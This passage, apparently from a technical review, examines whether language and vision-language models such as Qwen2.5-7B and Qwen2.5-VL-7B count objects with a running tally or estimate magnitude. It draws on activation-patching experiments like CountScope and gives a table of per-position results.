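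The intervention doesn't change the image, so total area, edge length and density can't explain the change in the model's answer. The answer must depend on which objects the model treats as relevant. Tallying requires selecting the relevant objects, so this result is the clearest support among these experiments for an object-based code.

The experiment still does not prove that the model keeps a tally, because marking a second object also increases the total area of marked objects, and the model could be estimating that area. Adding the mark to objects of different sizes would help distinguish the two, since a tally should increase by one regardless of the object's size. The experiment also covers only answers from 0 to 2, and a model might distinguish "none", "one" and "more than one" without adding anything up.

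### Running counts in text and images

A system that counts objects one at a time should have a running count, which reaches three at the third object. Hasani, Izadi and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Counting Mechanisms in Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, developed the CountScope method to look for such a count.

CountScope reads a number from a single token without training a probe. The researchers prepare a short text or image with a placeholder item, followed by a question about how many items there are. They copy the activity of one item from another list or image into the placeholder. If they copy the activity of the third "apple" in a list of five and the model answers "three", that token contains a running count of three. The model itself produces the number, so no probe could have learned to convert area into number.

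The table shows the average probability that the model answers with each item's position. The text results are for Qwen2.5-7B, a language model, and the image results are for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Items in images are ordered from left to right and top to bottom, as the language model receives the tokens.

| | 1st item | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical words in a list | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
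| Identical shapes in an image | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.34 | 0.76 |
| Objects in photographs | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.29 | 0.21 |

In text, the running count is almost perfect up to five and still has a probability of 0.84 at nine. In images it is much less reliable. The fourth shape, for example, more often gives "five" than "four", and the fourth object in a photograph usually gives "three".

Hasani and colleagues also tested whether the model uses the running count by copying the last items of one list over the first items of another. For example, suppose they copy the last two items of a five-item list, which carry the counts four and five, over the first two items of a four-item list. If the model continues counting from there, the remaining two items become six and seven, and it answers "seven" although the list has only four items. The language model did this very consistently when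 the question came before the list. They measured the effect with a score that is near 0 if the copying makes no difference and near 1 if the predicted answer fully replaces the original. The score was 0.90 for the language model with two copied items, and 0.42 to 0.43 for images.

Each new item seems to add one to the latest count, which would not happen if the model summed all the items at the end. In text, this is good evidence for a tally, although the model partly relies on punctuation. When Hasani and colleagues gave every comma in a list the activity of the first comma, the probability of the correct answer fell by 0.75 for lists of identical words and by 0.97 for mixed lists. The tally can also be wrong. After two apples, three oranges and four more apples, the running count for apples is usually four instead of six.

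For images, the evidence for a running count is weaker because the vision encoder lets every patch exchange information with all the others before the language model receives any tokens. A patch showing an object near the top can therefore contain information about objects below it, and background patches can also contain the total. On a grid of 3 by 3 patches, CountScope gave the correct total with a probability of 0.48 from the object patches and 0.44 from the background patches. On a 10 by 10 grid, with much more empty space, the probabilities were 0.42 and 0.61.

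The model could tally the objects and store the total in the background tokens. The total would also appear there if the vision encoder estimated a quantity for the whole image and spread it over the available tokens. As empty space increases, the representation of the total shifts toward the background, which suggests that it has no fixed location. An experimenter who edits only the object tokens may therefore miss much of it.

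Two further results are hard to explain with a single measure of the whole image. When an image contained several kinds of shape, an object's token usually gave the number of objects of its own kind, not the total. Drawing lines to divide images of 10 to 20 objects into four regions raised accuracy from 10.0% to 50.4%. The lines hardly change the density or total area of the objects, but they could help the model count or estimate each region separately.

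In the image experiments, each object was the size of one patch, so the total area of the objects seen so far was exactly proportional to their number. The experiments therefore can't distinguish a running count from a running measure of area, which would require objects of different sizes. The model also counted poorly, with 31% to 44% accuracy on images of one to nine identical shapes. Hasani and colleagues' image results thus partly support a tally for small sets, mixed with information about the whole image that fits either kind of code.

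Larger counts also appear later in the network. When Hasani and colleagues limited how many layers of activity they copied, small counts became readable after about 5 layers and the largest after about 16, in both text and images. A tally would produce this pattern if each step needed more processing, but a magnitude code could too, if distinguishing 8 from 9 takes more layers than distinguishing 1 from 2.

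*Getting to the Point* (2026) reports a related pattern in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. When researchers trained the model to answer directly, the layer at which it stopped relying on the image tokens depended on the number of objects. When they trained it to point to the objects before answering, that layer was about the same for every number. This is likely because the model can then count the points it has written down, which makes the task much more like counting the words in a list.
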